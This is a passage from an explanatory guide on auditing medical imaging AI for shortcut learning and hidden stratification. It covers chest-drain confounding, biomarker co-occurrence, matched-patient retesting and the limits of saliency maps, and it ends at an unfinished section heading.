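Even accurate labels would be a problem if they put very different patients in one category. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues call this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). Patients in a hidden subgroup share a label with others but differ from them in a way the labels don't record. If the model does badly on a small subgroup, its overall score may barely change.

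Their main example is a published pneumothorax model trained on the NIH chest X-rays, the largest of the three collections in the 2018 pneumonia study. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and found that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in patients without a chest drain. Like the chest tubes in Zech and colleagues' example, a drain means that the patient is already under care, whereas an untreated pneumothorax can kill. The radiologist then recorded which patients with a pneumothorax in the test set had a drain.

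| Patients with pneumothorax | AUC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | not reported |
| With a chest drain (80%) | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a chest drain (20%) | 0.77 | 0.60 |

These figures don't quite fit together. If both groups were compared with the same healthy patients, the overall AUC would be the weighted average, 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91, not 0.87. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues may have used different comparison groups. The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 is large enough that this hardly affects the conclusion that the model performed worst in the patients for whom an alert would matter most. The gap does not prove that the network responded to the drain itself, since treated patients might also have had larger, more visible collapses.

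Suppose 100 patients have a pneumothorax, 80 with a drain and 20 without. A model's sensitivity is 95% in the patients with a drain and 50% in those without.

- Treated: 0.95 × 80 = 76 caught.
- Untreated: 0.50 × 20 = 10 caught.
- Overall: 86 of 100, a sensitivity of 86%.

The hospital bought the alert to find the 20 untreated patients, but it misses half of them. Raising sensitivity in treated patients to 100% would lift overall sensitivity to 90% without helping anyone who needs the alert. Overall sensitivity also depends on the proportion of patients who have been treated. In an emergency department where 90% of pneumothoraces are untreated, the same model would have an overall sensitivity of 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 50% = 54.5%.

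A model can also do worse on a hidden subgroup when no misleading cue is involved. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also examined a hip fracture model with an AUC of 0.994. It caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which are hard for anyone to see. Doctors would most want a second opinion on these subtle fractures, which made up 6% of the total but, going by these percentages, about a third of the misses.

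Clinicians can list the important subgroups in advance and have them labelled in the test set, but this works only for subgroups they think of. They can also read through the model's errors, which is how the drains were noticed, though a reader may overlook a rare pattern. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also used software to group the pneumothorax images by the network's internal representation of them. In the group with the most errors, 17% of images showed a drain, compared with 84% in the group with the fewest. On a set of bone X-rays, the same method barely separated the known subgroups.

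This work is still needed even if developers compare results by age, sex or scanner. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises developers to test each relevant subset separately, which requires data identifying who belongs to it. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that such comparisons miss anything the clinical records leave out. The NIH dataset's disease labels did not record the drains, so the specification has to name "untreated" as a subgroup before anyone will pay a radiologist to identify those cases.

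### Targets that no clinician can see

A radiologist can check whether a model's flag matches a visible collapsed lung, but a pathologist cannot check a biomarker prediction this way. Biomarkers are molecular features of a tumour, such as gene mutations, that help doctors choose a treatment. Laboratories measure them with molecular tests or special stains, and developers hope to save time and money by training models to predict the results from ordinary slides of tumour tissue. The laboratory results used as labels are usually reliable, but nobody can write a full list of the visual cues that would be acceptable for a model to use.

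For some biomarkers, a partial list of visible signs exists. Microsatellite instability (MSI) is a state in which a tumour accumulates many mutations because its DNA repair has failed. Popa, Șiancu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* that pathologists suspected MSI from ordinary slides long before AI, because these tumours often contain pools of mucus and dense crowds of immune cells. What a model learns to detect still depends on the laboratory method used as the reference standard. One method tests for missing repair proteins and another for the resulting DNA changes. The two usually agree, but models trained on different methods learn slightly different tasks.

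Mutations in the BRAF gene are a harder case because they often occur in colorectal tumours that also have MSI, so a model can predict BRAF by recognizing MSI. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 tumours have MSI. Half of those 100 have a BRAF mutation, as do 50 of the 900 tumours without MSI. A model that recognizes MSI perfectly, and nothing else, flags 50 of the 100 tumours with a BRAF mutation and wrongly flags 50 of the 900 tumours without the mutation. Its AUC for BRAF is (0.50 + 0.944) ÷ 2 = 0.72. But it gives every tumour with MSI the same score, and does the same for tumours without MSI, so its AUC within each group is 0.5.

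Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026), in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, ran this kind of stratified test on real models. Their data covered 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. The procedure had four steps:

1. Within each dataset, find pairs of biomarkers that occur together more or less often than chance would produce.
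2. Train a model to predict one biomarker from the slides.
3. Divide the test patients by a linked factor, such as a second biomarker, the number of mutations or the tumour's grade (a pathologist's rating of how abnormal it looks), and calculate the AUC within each group.
4. Use permutation tests, which repeat the calculation on shuffled data, to judge whether the differences could be due to chance.

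Dividing patients by MSI status substantially reduced the AUC for BRAF, and dividing them by BRAF status did the same to the AUC for MSI. Doctors treat tumours that have MSI with immunotherapy, and tumours that have the common BRAF mutation with drugs that block the mutated protein's signals. A model that confuses the two could therefore have a high AUC and still lead doctors to the wrong treatment.

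Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File*, which contains the team's exchanges with the journal's reviewers, gives figures for other biomarkers. Among 717 White patients with breast cancer, a model predicting oestrogen receptor status had an AUC of 0.85 overall but 0.66 in the lowest-grade tumours. The team restricted this analysis to one ethnic group to check that differences between populations weren't causing the drop. In endometrial cancer, a model predicting TP53 mutations had an AUC of 0.70 among high-grade tumours in the dataset used for training, but 0.36, which is worse than guessing, among those in a second dataset.

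Dawood and colleagues attribute this fall to a different link between TP53 and grade in the second dataset, but that can't be the whole explanation. A model that had learned only to separate high-grade tumours from low-grade ones would score about 0.5 when every tumour is high-grade. Either another association must have reversed, or the group was small enough for chance to affect the score.

One reviewer asked whether the particular models caused the problem. The team had used two common designs, and added a third based on TITAN, a foundation model pre-trained on 330,000 slides. They also trained a version that predicted all the biomarkers at once. The AUC still dropped when measured within groups, so a fault in one design is an unlikely explanation.

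The comparison with grade is the most practical result, because pathologists already record grade for every patient. University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology*, the press release for the study, reports model accuracy of just over 80% for certain prediction tasks, compared with about 75% for grade alone. A developer who reported only the 80% figure would be crediting the model with information the hospital already had.

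A fall in AUC within a grade is limited evidence of a shortcut, because AUC can also fall when the model detects a real effect of the mutation. If a mutation makes cell nuclei look abnormal, for example, those nuclei also raise the tumour's grade. Comparing only tumours of the same grade then removes some of the mutation's real effect along with any shortcut. The stratified test is therefore a better measure of how much the model adds to what pathologists already know than of whether it has learned the right biology.

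How accurate a model must be depends on how clinicians will use its result. Another reviewer asked why an oncologist would accept 90% accuracy for oestrogen receptor status when a routine stain measures the receptor directly. Dawood and colleagues replied that current models should not replace such tests, but could help decide which patients to test first, or help with old samples that have no tissue left. Popa and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for colorectal cancer.

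### Whether users must know what a model responds to

If a model is accurate enough, it might not matter that nobody can explain how it works. The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine already accepts this. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood its mechanism. He thinks hospitals should demand careful evidence that a model is accurate for a defined use, and that insisting on explanations could deprive patients of a more accurate tool.

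In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam recommended thorough validation instead of relying on explanations to justify individual decisions. A saliency map may highlight part of the lung, but it doesn't show whether the model responded to the disease there or to something else in the same place. Clinicians tend to assume that the model used whatever they would have used.

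Others regard understanding as a requirement. Julia Amann and colleagues argued in 2020 that leaving out explainability threatens core values of medicine, including the patient's ability to give informed consent. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin agreed in 2019 that explanations added afterwards are unreliable, but her conclusion was the opposite of London's. She wanted developers to use models whose reasoning people can follow directly when the stakes are high, and disputed that this usually reduces accuracy. Her strongest examples used tables of patient data, where each input, unlike a pixel, already has a meaning.

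The aspirin comparison is only as strong as the evidence for the model. Trials measured what happened to patients who took aspirin, while most imaging studies measure agreement with a label. The pneumothorax model had a respectable AUC when judged against labels. Testing it only on untreated patients would have exposed the weakness without anyone having to explain how the model worked, which supports London and Ghassemi's group. But someone first had to suspect that drains mattered. A clinician reading one scan therefore probably doesn't need to know how the model reached its answer, but the people who validate the model need to know which cues it might depend on so that they can decide which patients to test it on.

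Human expectations about cues can also be wrong, so rejecting every unfamiliar association would mean rejecting any real sign that pathologists had not yet noticed. Some unfamiliar associations do look like errors, though. *Determining breast cancer biomarker status and associated morphological features using deep learning* describes a model that mostly classified mucus-producing breast tumours as negative for hormone receptors, although other studies find most of them positive. The likely causes include too few examples in training.

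### When a correlated cue is a legitimate sign

Doctors routinely use cues that are merely correlated with a disease, so correlation alone is no reason to reject a cue. A cue is legitimate for a particular use of the model if it remains correlated with the disease in the patients who will be scanned, is present before the decision the model is meant to inform, and leads to the right care when acted on.

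| Cue | Use | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Chest drain | Alert for untreated pneumothorax | Error: it appears only after treatment |
| Chest drain | Counting patients treated last year | Legitimate: treatment is what the hospital wants to count |
| Dense immune cells in a tumour | Choosing whom to test first for MSI | Legitimate: MSI tends to produce them, and a laboratory test follows |
| Tissue signs of MSI | Choosing a drug that targets BRAF | Error: many tumours have one without the other |
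| Tumour grade | Predicting the oestrogen receptor | Legitimate for triage, but adds nothing to the pathologist's own rating |

Some cues remain hard to classify. Air under the skin of the chest often accompanies a pneumothorax, because it can leak from the same injury, but it can also appear after a doctor inserts a drain. It is a useful sign in a patient who has just arrived after a car crash, but it may mostly indicate treatment on a ward full of treated patients. The specification should list such a cue as disputed and require separate results for patients with and without it.

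## Checking the data for unintended cues

The specification covers only the cues its writers thought of. In a data audit, the auditor looks for other cues by searching the records kept with the images for anything that correlates with the label. The six steps below start with the one that takes the least work. Steps 1 to 4 need no imaging model, step 5 trains one on a task chosen to have no clinical use, and step 6 retests the finished disease model. The auditor should check the test set as well as the training set.

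### Step 1: tabulate the label

The auditor counts how often the label is positive for each hospital, scanner model, view, date, department, age band, sex and treatment. Much of this information is in the header the scanner attaches to each image file, and the rest is in the patient's record. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, also recommend recording how the dataset was made, including who was eligible, who labelled the images and how.

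Here is one such table for an invented set of 1,000 chest X-rays.

| X-ray machine | Ill | Healthy | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable | 140 | 160 | 47% |
| Fixed | 60 | 640 | 9% |

Patients who had a portable X-ray are more than five times as likely to be ill, so the machine type needs following up.

Comparing each variable with the diagnosis across the whole dataset can miss associations that appear only on some scanners. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, compared 19 variables with hip fracture in X-rays from Mount Sinai. Fifteen were associated with fracture overall. The other four were each associated with fracture on at least one scanner, though with 12 scanners to check, some of those associations could be due to chance.

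Missing values need their own row, because they may indicate that a scan came from a particular hospital or a hurried emergency. *OpenBrain* (2026), a release of computer-generated brain maps, reports that the scans its quality checks flagged were more often missing the patient's age and health status. Scans of children and of people over 65 also appeared more likely to be flagged, but this may be because they came from particular source datasets. Tabulating age against source would help show whether age or source explains the difference.

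### Step 2: draw the causal diagram

A causal diagram shows how a correlation from step 1 could reach the image. *No Fair Lunch* (2023), a guide to dataset bias in medical imaging, explains the notation, in which each point is a variable and an arrow from A to B means that A causes B. The auditor draws the disease, the image, the label and the variables from step 1, then adds the arrows with help from people who know how the hospital works.

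The direction of the causal arrow between image and label is easy to get wrong. Castro and colleagues suggest imagining that someone had digitally edited the image before it was labelled. If the label could have changed, the image is a cause of the label. A dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious" on a picture of a mole could change, but a biopsy result could not, because it comes from the tissue. Labels taken from radiology reports are a mixed case, since the radiologist looks at the image but may also know the patient's blood results.

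The auditor then traces every route between the label and the image, following arrows in either direction, and marks the routes that don't pass through the visible disease. For pneumonia, the list of marked routes might begin like this.

| Route | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| label ← pneumonia → haze in the lung → image | None needed: this is the intended route |
| label ← pneumonia → too ill to walk → portable machine → image | Machine type |
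| label ← radiologists' wording ← hospital → scanner → image | Hospital and scanner model |
| label ← pneumonia → treatment → tubes → image | Treatment, with times |
| label ← pneumonia ← age → shape of bones and heart → image | Age |

A route on which two arrows point into the same variable normally creates no correlation between the variables at its ends, but it can if researchers selected patients by that shared variable. Castro and colleagues note that doctors biopsy a mole only if it looks suspicious, so a dataset with biopsy labels doesn't represent moles in general. Suppose doctors also biopsied harmless-looking moles in patients who had already had melanoma. Almost all the harmless-looking moles in the dataset would then belong to patients with a history of melanoma. Appearance and history would be correlated in the dataset even if they were unrelated in the clinic.

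The diagram is a set of assumptions. Leaving out an arrow assumes that one thing has no direct effect on another, and the data alone usually can't settle whether that is true. The diagram is still useful because colleagues can dispute a particular arrow. It also shows which routes have no corresponding record, and the auditor should list these as untested.

### Step 3: look for leakage and mismatched sources

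Data leakage happens when information from the test set reaches the model during development. Developers can cause it by repeatedly checking a model on the same test set and adjusting it in response, as Castro and colleagues warn. In imaging, it also happens when the same image, or different images of the same patient, appear in both the training and test sets.

In *Code-Free Automated Machine-Learning (AutoML) Classification of Curated MRI Images*, Bachir, Nawathey and colleagues (2026) used a Google service to sort public brain MRI images into five rare diseases. They computed a hash, a short code derived from a file's contents, for each of 2,000 images and found 12 duplicates, including files that appeared in more than one part of the dataset's original split. After removing the duplicates, they split the remaining images again at random, with 80% for training. The model then classified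 all 200 test images correctly.

Hashes detect only exact copies. Re-saving an image changes its hash, and neighbouring slices of one brain have different hashes. The dataset had no patient identifiers, so Bachir and colleagues could not tell whether any patients had images in both the training and test sets. If each patient had three images, a test image would have a 96% chance of sharing its patient with at least one training image (1 − 0.2 × 0.2). With ten images per patient, this overlap would be almost certain.

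Bachir and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that their model can diagnose patients. They also note that there may be fewer independent cases than images. Their confidence interval for accuracy, 98.2% to 100%, treats the 200 images as independent. If the images came from only 20 patients and we counted each patient once, its lower bound would be about 83%.

Developers should split the data by patient identifier before doing anything else, so that no patient's images appear in both the training and test sets. They should then search for near-copies with software that compares the images. Without identifiers, a developer can't establish that a test score applies to new patients.

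A different problem arises when images of ill and healthy patients come from different sources. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers combined X-rays of infected patients from one collection with X-rays of uninfected patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee called this arrangement "near worst-case confounding" in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). They examined models built this way and concluded that shortcuts accounted for most of the models' performance.

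A 2021 systematic review by Michael Roberts and colleagues found no COVID-19 imaging model ready for clinical use. *The Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Imaging of COVID-19 Patients* summarises their reasons, which included biased datasets and insufficient validation. *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* cites a study by Pedrosa and colleagues in which models scored highly when trained and tested on the same dataset but much lower when tested on a different one.

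The table from step 1 makes this problem obvious, because one source has no healthy patients and the other has no ill ones. The matching in step 6 can't fix it, since neither source has both ill and healthy patients to match with each other. The developers have to collect new images, taking and processing them in the same way for both groups.

### Step 4: predict the label from metadata alone

Metadata are the facts recorded about an image, as opposed to its pixels. In the invented table above, 70% of ill patients and 20% of healthy patients had a portable X-ray. Suppose a model scores patients only by machine type, giving portable X-rays the higher score. Its AUC can be calculated in the same way as for the hospital-only score in the pneumonia study, by comparing a random ill patient with a random healthy one.

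- The ill patient had a portable X-ray and the healthy one did not: 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The ranking is right.
- Both had the same type: 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38. Ties count half, which gives 0.19.
- Only the healthy patient had a portable X-ray: 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The ranking is wrong.

Ranking every portable X-ray above every fixed one, without using the images themselves, gives an AUC of 0.56 + 0.19 = 0.75. An image model that also ranked them this way would need an AUC of only 0.71 within each type to score 0.83 overall (0.56 + 0.38 × 0.71).

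When there are many variables, the auditor fits a simple statistical model, such as logistic regression, to the training patients' metadata and tests it on the same test patients as the image model. Badgeley and colleagues used only variables known when the X-ray was taken. Hospital process variables, such as the scanner and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, predicted hip fracture with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the image model.

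Adding the image to the process variables did not raise the AUC above 0.89. But in a second comparison that also included patient details such as age and recent falls, adding the image raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.91. The images may therefore have added some information, but most of the combined model's predictive performance was achievable without them.

A high metadata score does not show that the image contains the same information. In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) therefore measure each variable's utility, which is the strength of its link to the label, and its detectability, which is how well a model can infer it from the image. They applied the method to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin images, with malignant or benign as the label.

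| Variable | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image dimensions are the most likely unintended cues, probably because they indicate which camera or clinic produced the picture. This information remained even though the team had resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions, which is a common precaution. Even a utility of 0.05 can matter. When the team trained models with an artificial cue of similar strength, the AUC fell by about 0.2 in the worst case. An audit limited to age, sex and skin colour would have missed the variables with the highest scores.

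Drenkow and colleagues present these results as hypotheses about what a model might use. They left out images with any missing values, so the skin audit could not show whether missing values were a cue. In a separate test on intensive care records, missing values made up a large share of the most detectable potential shortcuts.

### Step 5: train on an outcome the image cannot contain

If a network can predict something that an image could not plausibly show, the dataset must contain indirect cues to the answer. Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling demonstrated this in 2024 by training networks to predict whether patients avoided drinking beer or eating refried beans. They used more than 25,000 X-rays (Medical Economics, 2024) from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of knee arthritis.

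*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, an article on the language people use about AI, reports that the networks predicted beer drinking from knee X-rays with moderate accuracy. *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don't*, the announcement from the researchers' institution, Dartmouth Health, attributes this result to confounders such as differences in X-ray equipment and clinical site markers. A network could also learn the year an X-ray was taken. Attempts to remove the confounders had little success because, when one cue was blocked, the network used another.

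Beer drinking varies with sex, age and body weight, all of which may affect how a knee looks, so it is an imperfect example of an outcome that should be impossible to predict from a knee image. The experiment shows that a network can predict a medically meaningless outcome, but it does not show that every cue the network used came from the equipment or the site.

Badgeley and colleagues' data provide a clearer example, although they did not intend it as one. Their models predicted better than chance which of two radiologists would read an X-ray and whether the report would take longer than usual. Neither had happened when the X-ray was taken, so the models must have relied on something related to them, such as the type of patient or the scanner.

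To check step 3, an auditor can also assign each patient a label by coin flip and train a model to predict it. No model can predict the label for a new patient, so a test AUC clearly above 0.5 means that the same patients, or copies of their images, are in both the training and test sets.

When researchers claim that a network has found a sign no doctor can see, a useful comparison is its score on an outcome the images should not reveal, such as beer drinking. If the network predicts a future disease only slightly better than it predicts that outcome, its disease score is poor evidence of a new biological sign. Hill argues that the burden of proof should be much higher for claims of such discoveries.

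### Step 6: retest on matched patients

The final step tests whether the disease model still works when the suspected confounders no longer predict the label. For each ill patient, the auditor finds a healthy patient who is similar in age, scanner, department and any other suspected confounders. The model then scores these patients without retraining. If the model relies on signs of the disease, it should still separate the two groups, although the matched healthy patients may be harder to distinguish from the ill ones.

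The hip fracture study by Badgeley and colleagues is the clearest example. They collected 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients, and 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture according to the radiologist's report. They put all of a patient's images in either the training set or the test set. The test set contained 5,970 X-rays, including 207 labelled as showing a fracture.

They then built four smaller test sets, each with the 207 fracture cases and about as many X-rays without a fracture. For one set, they chose the non-fracture X-rays at random. For the others, they calculated how different each fracture case was from every available non-fracture X-ray and repeatedly selected the closest unused match.

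| Variables matched | X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None (random controls) | 416 | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 405 | 0.76 |
| Age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent fall | 416 | 0.67 |
| All of these plus hospital process variables | 411 | 0.52 |

The confidence interval for the last figure runs from 0.46 to 0.58, so the model might have had no ability beyond the matched variables. Matching on age and sex alone hardly changed the AUC, so it would not have revealed this.

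The fracture model's design helps explain why it failed so completely. Badgeley and colleagues wanted to compare many models quickly, so they used a network that other researchers had trained on everyday photographs. They shrank each X-ray to 299 × 299 pixels and reduced the network's output to ten numbers, which were the fracture model's only input. Scanner model was the best predictor of eight of those numbers. The training set also had only 572 fracture images. A network trained more thoroughly on hip X-rays might have learned to detect fractures.

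A hip fracture model built by William Gale and colleagues in Adelaide scored 0.99 on both random and matched controls. It first cropped the image to the hip joint, then examined the joint at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. Its training set was about twice as large as the previous model's, with a fracture rate of 12%. The Adelaide data had fewer variables to match on, which made the test easier to pass. Even so, the result shows that a good model can keep its score when controls are matched.

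A model that relies on real risk factors can still cause problems. A radiologist who knows that a patient has fallen may treat the model's score as separate evidence, even though the score already partly reflects the fall. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score with patient details as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that allowed for the overlap.

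### Encoding a cue is not the same as relying on it

Step 6 is needed because the earlier steps can only show that a cue is available. A model encodes a cue if the cue can be read from its internal representation, the set of numbers it calculates from an image before giving an answer. It relies on the cue if changing the cue changes the answer.

Suppose a pneumonia model calculates two numbers, one for haze in the lungs and one for the type of X-ray machine, and its final score is 2 × haze + *w* × machine. Anyone who can see those two numbers could identify the machine type perfectly, whatever the value of *w*. But if *w* is 0, the model encodes the machine type without using it to calculate the score.

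In Badgeley and colleagues' study, the ten numbers were enough to identify the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00, although they came from a network trained on everyday photographs. The scanner information was present before anyone had trained a fracture model, so its presence could not show what that model would use, and the evidence of reliance came from the matched test.

In the best-known case, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022), networks were trained to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. Radiologists generally can't do this. On chest X-rays, the AUC was 0.94 to 0.99 on test images from the same dataset as the training images, and 0.96 to 0.98 on images from a different one. It reached 0.96 for chest CT and 0.81 for mammograms.

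The team looked for an explanation by predicting race from suspected confounders alone, much as in step 4. Body mass index gave an AUC of 0.55, disease labels at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and body shape together about 0.65. However, a network trained on data with equal disease rates across groups scored only 0.75, so disease patterns may have played a part.

Networks could also predict race from images filtered so heavily that the radiologists could not tell they were X-rays. In most cases, networks could predict race from one ninth of the image as well as from the whole image. Deleting the pixels that reveal race is therefore unlikely to prevent the prediction.

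Gichoya and colleagues trained these networks specifically to recognise race. Their results show that the images contain racial information that a disease model could use, but not that any disease model does use it. They say that they did not establish new racial disparities in model performance, but also that AI models appear to use race to produce different health outcomes. They base that claim on their result combined with disparities found in earlier studies, which could have other causes, such as differences in label accuracy. To show that a disease model relies on race, researchers would have to change the racial cues while keeping the disease the same, or at least compare closely matched patients.

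How well models predict demographics also varies with the type of data. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that models could predict age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos, but were much worse at race and did not generalise well to another institution. Their predictions of race seemed to depend on known confounders. By contrast, *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) found that models could learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. Such cues are detectable so often that detectability alone can't be a reason to reject a model.

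A model may not rely on a cue even when the cue correlates perfectly with the label. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) built training sets of breast MRI slices in which one chosen variable matched the tumour label exactly. In one set, every slice with a tumour came from a 1.5-tesla scanner and every slice without one came from a 3-tesla scanner. They then measured accuracy on new patients with the same correlation and on patients without it.

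| Variable linked to the label | Accuracy with the link | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Magnet strength | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Ethnicity | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Menopause status | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Type of surgery | 0.70 | 0.74 |

The network relied almost entirely on magnet strength, although Won and colleagues could not see the difference between the two kinds of scan. Type of surgery caused no drop. The datasets differed in size, so the smaller differences in the table may not mean much. But the strength of a correlation in step 1 is clearly a poor guide to how much a model will depend on it.

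Testing whether images encode a cue is most useful when the result is negative. If several well-trained networks can't detect the cue, a disease model is unlikely to be using it, and the auditor can concentrate on other cues.

### What the audit misses

The most serious gap in this kind of audit is that it misses cues nobody recorded. If an image contains a monitoring wire or a strip of surgical tape and no field mentions it, the cue won't appear in the tables or the metadata model, and the auditor can't match patients on it. An audit of this kind could not detect the chest drains in the pneumothorax data until a radiologist looked for them. Badgeley and colleagues point out that the largest public radiology datasets do not include scanner settings or hospital process variables, so an outside auditor can't run the group's full matched test on those datasets.

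Recorded variables can also be too incomplete to use. About a third of the hip X-rays had no department listed. Badgeley and colleagues treated "missing" as its own category when matching, so a ward patient and an outpatient could count as a match if both fields were blank. Broad categories cause a similar problem, since two patients may match on "emergency department" even though one had a portable X-ray in the resuscitation room and the other walked to a fixed machine.

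Passing step 6 is therefore stronger evidence for a model with a higher AUC. To explain an AUC of 0.99 by itself, an unrecorded yes-or-no cue would have to separate the images almost perfectly, for example by appearing in 99% of fracture images and 1% of the rest. A cue as common as the portable machine in the invented example would be enough to explain an AUC of 0.75. For a model with a score near 0.75, the auditor has to examine and alter the images themselves to find out whether an unrecorded cue is responsible.

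## Testing which image features drive the model's answer

Developers of some older systems chose the image features themselves, so no experiments were needed to identify them. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes the M1000 ImageChecker, a mammogram reader that US regulators approved in 1998. Its developers programmed it to detect clusters of at least three bright spots and lines radiating from a single point. A neural network derives its own features during training, so testers have to discover them afterwards by examining and altering images.

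The choice of test depends on how much access the tester has to the model. A hospital that has bought a model can usually submit images and read the scores, which is enough to test whether hiding part of an image or adding a cue changes the score. Gradient-based saliency maps also require the model's weights, and some other tests require training new models.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a prediction. To make the simplest kind, software calculates a gradient for each pixel, which is how fast the trained model's score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. It then highlights the pixels with the largest gradients.

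A plain gradient can miss a feature that determines the model's answer. Suppose a model's score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as a marker's brightness goes from 0 to 0.2, then stays at 1. In an image where the marker's brightness is 0.8, the gradient is zero, yet removing the marker would reduce the score to 0. The integrated gradients method avoids this problem by fading the image in from a blank reference and averaging the gradient along the way. Here, the gradient is 5 for the first quarter of the fade and 0 afterwards, an average of 1.25. Multiplying that by the total change in brightness gives 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, so the method attributes the whole score to the marker.

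Expected gradients, a later version, uses many real images as references and averages the results. The credit given to pixel *i* is the average of

(*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) × ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*, with the gradient taken at *x′* + α(*x* − *x′*)

where *f* is the model's score, *x* is the image, *x′* is a reference image and α is a random point between 0 and 1 along the fade. If a pixel has the same value in the image and the reference, that reference gives it no credit, so the choice of references affects the map.

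Class activation mapping (CAM) works at a coarser scale. Near its output, a convolutional network holds a stack of small grids called feature maps, each recording where one learned pattern appears. Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, set out the calculation:

1. Multiply each feature map by the weight the network gives that pattern when scoring the disease.
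2. Add up the results at each position.
3. Replace negative totals with zero, which keeps only the evidence for the disease.
4. Rescale the grid so that it runs from 0 to 1.
5. Enlarge it to the size of the image.

Grad-CAM, a widely used variant, calculates the weights from gradients and so works with more kinds of network. Because of step 4, a map can have a bright spot even when the evidence for the disease is negligible. The grid is also coarse, with only 7 × 7 cells in a DenseNet-121 that takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, so a small marker blurs into its surroundings.

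In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and separately trained networks on shuffled labels. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM gave different maps after these changes, as they should if the maps depend on what the model has learned. Guided backpropagation gave nearly the same map for the randomized network as for the trained one, because it was mostly tracing edges in the image.

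A method that passes this check may still be poor at finding shortcuts. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues trained models to depend on a planted cue, such as a text tag or a blurred background, and tested whether explanation methods would reveal it to someone who did not know what to look for. The methods were ineffective, especially for the blur. Some maps also highlighted the cue in models that did not use it.

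Other researchers have compared saliency maps with outlines drawn by radiologists. Nishanth Arun and colleagues (2021) tested eight saliency methods on X-rays of pneumothorax and pneumonia. They checked whether the maps matched the outlines, changed when the model's weights were randomised, and stayed similar across similar models. Every method failed at least one test. Adriel Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared seven methods on ten chest X-ray findings. Grad-CAM generally came closest to the radiologists' outlines, but all seven did worse than a human benchmark, particularly on findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

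When a map matches an outline poorly, the map may be inaccurate, or it may correctly show that the model relies on the wrong part of the image. Adebayo's planted cues make it possible to tell these cases apart because the researchers know what the model uses.

Heatmaps can be a poor guide to how much a feature contributes to a model's performance, even when they highlight it consistently. Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* reports a study by Paul Yi and colleagues, who trained networks to tell normal from abnormal X-rays of the arm and hand. On the original images, the heatmaps emphasised the printed labels, such as left and right markers, in 89% of 500 test images. But a network trained with the labels covered had an AUC of 0.857, slightly above the original 0.844, and one given only the labels scored 0.638. The labels carried some information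 about the diagnosis, but a network could do just as well without them.

Newer studies measure heatmaps as well as displaying them. Batchuluun and colleagues calculate how much of the heatmap falls outside the lungs, and they train the model to keep it inside. After such training, a heatmap confined to the lungs is no longer independent evidence that the model uses them. *Beyond Classification* (Bai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined a vision transformer, a newer type of network that divides an image into patches. The model could classify breast ultrasound images reliably while the patches with the highest relevance scores lay outside the tumour. The score measures how similar each patch's internal representation is to that of the whole image. A patch can score highly without having influenced the answer, so testers would still have to remove the high-scoring patches and see whether the prediction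 changed.

Testers who use saliency maps should look at a random sample of the maps that is large enough to reveal a pattern, with help from someone who knows the anatomy. DeGrave found that several groups developing COVID-19 models had published only one to three maps each and reported no shortcuts.

### Hiding parts of the image

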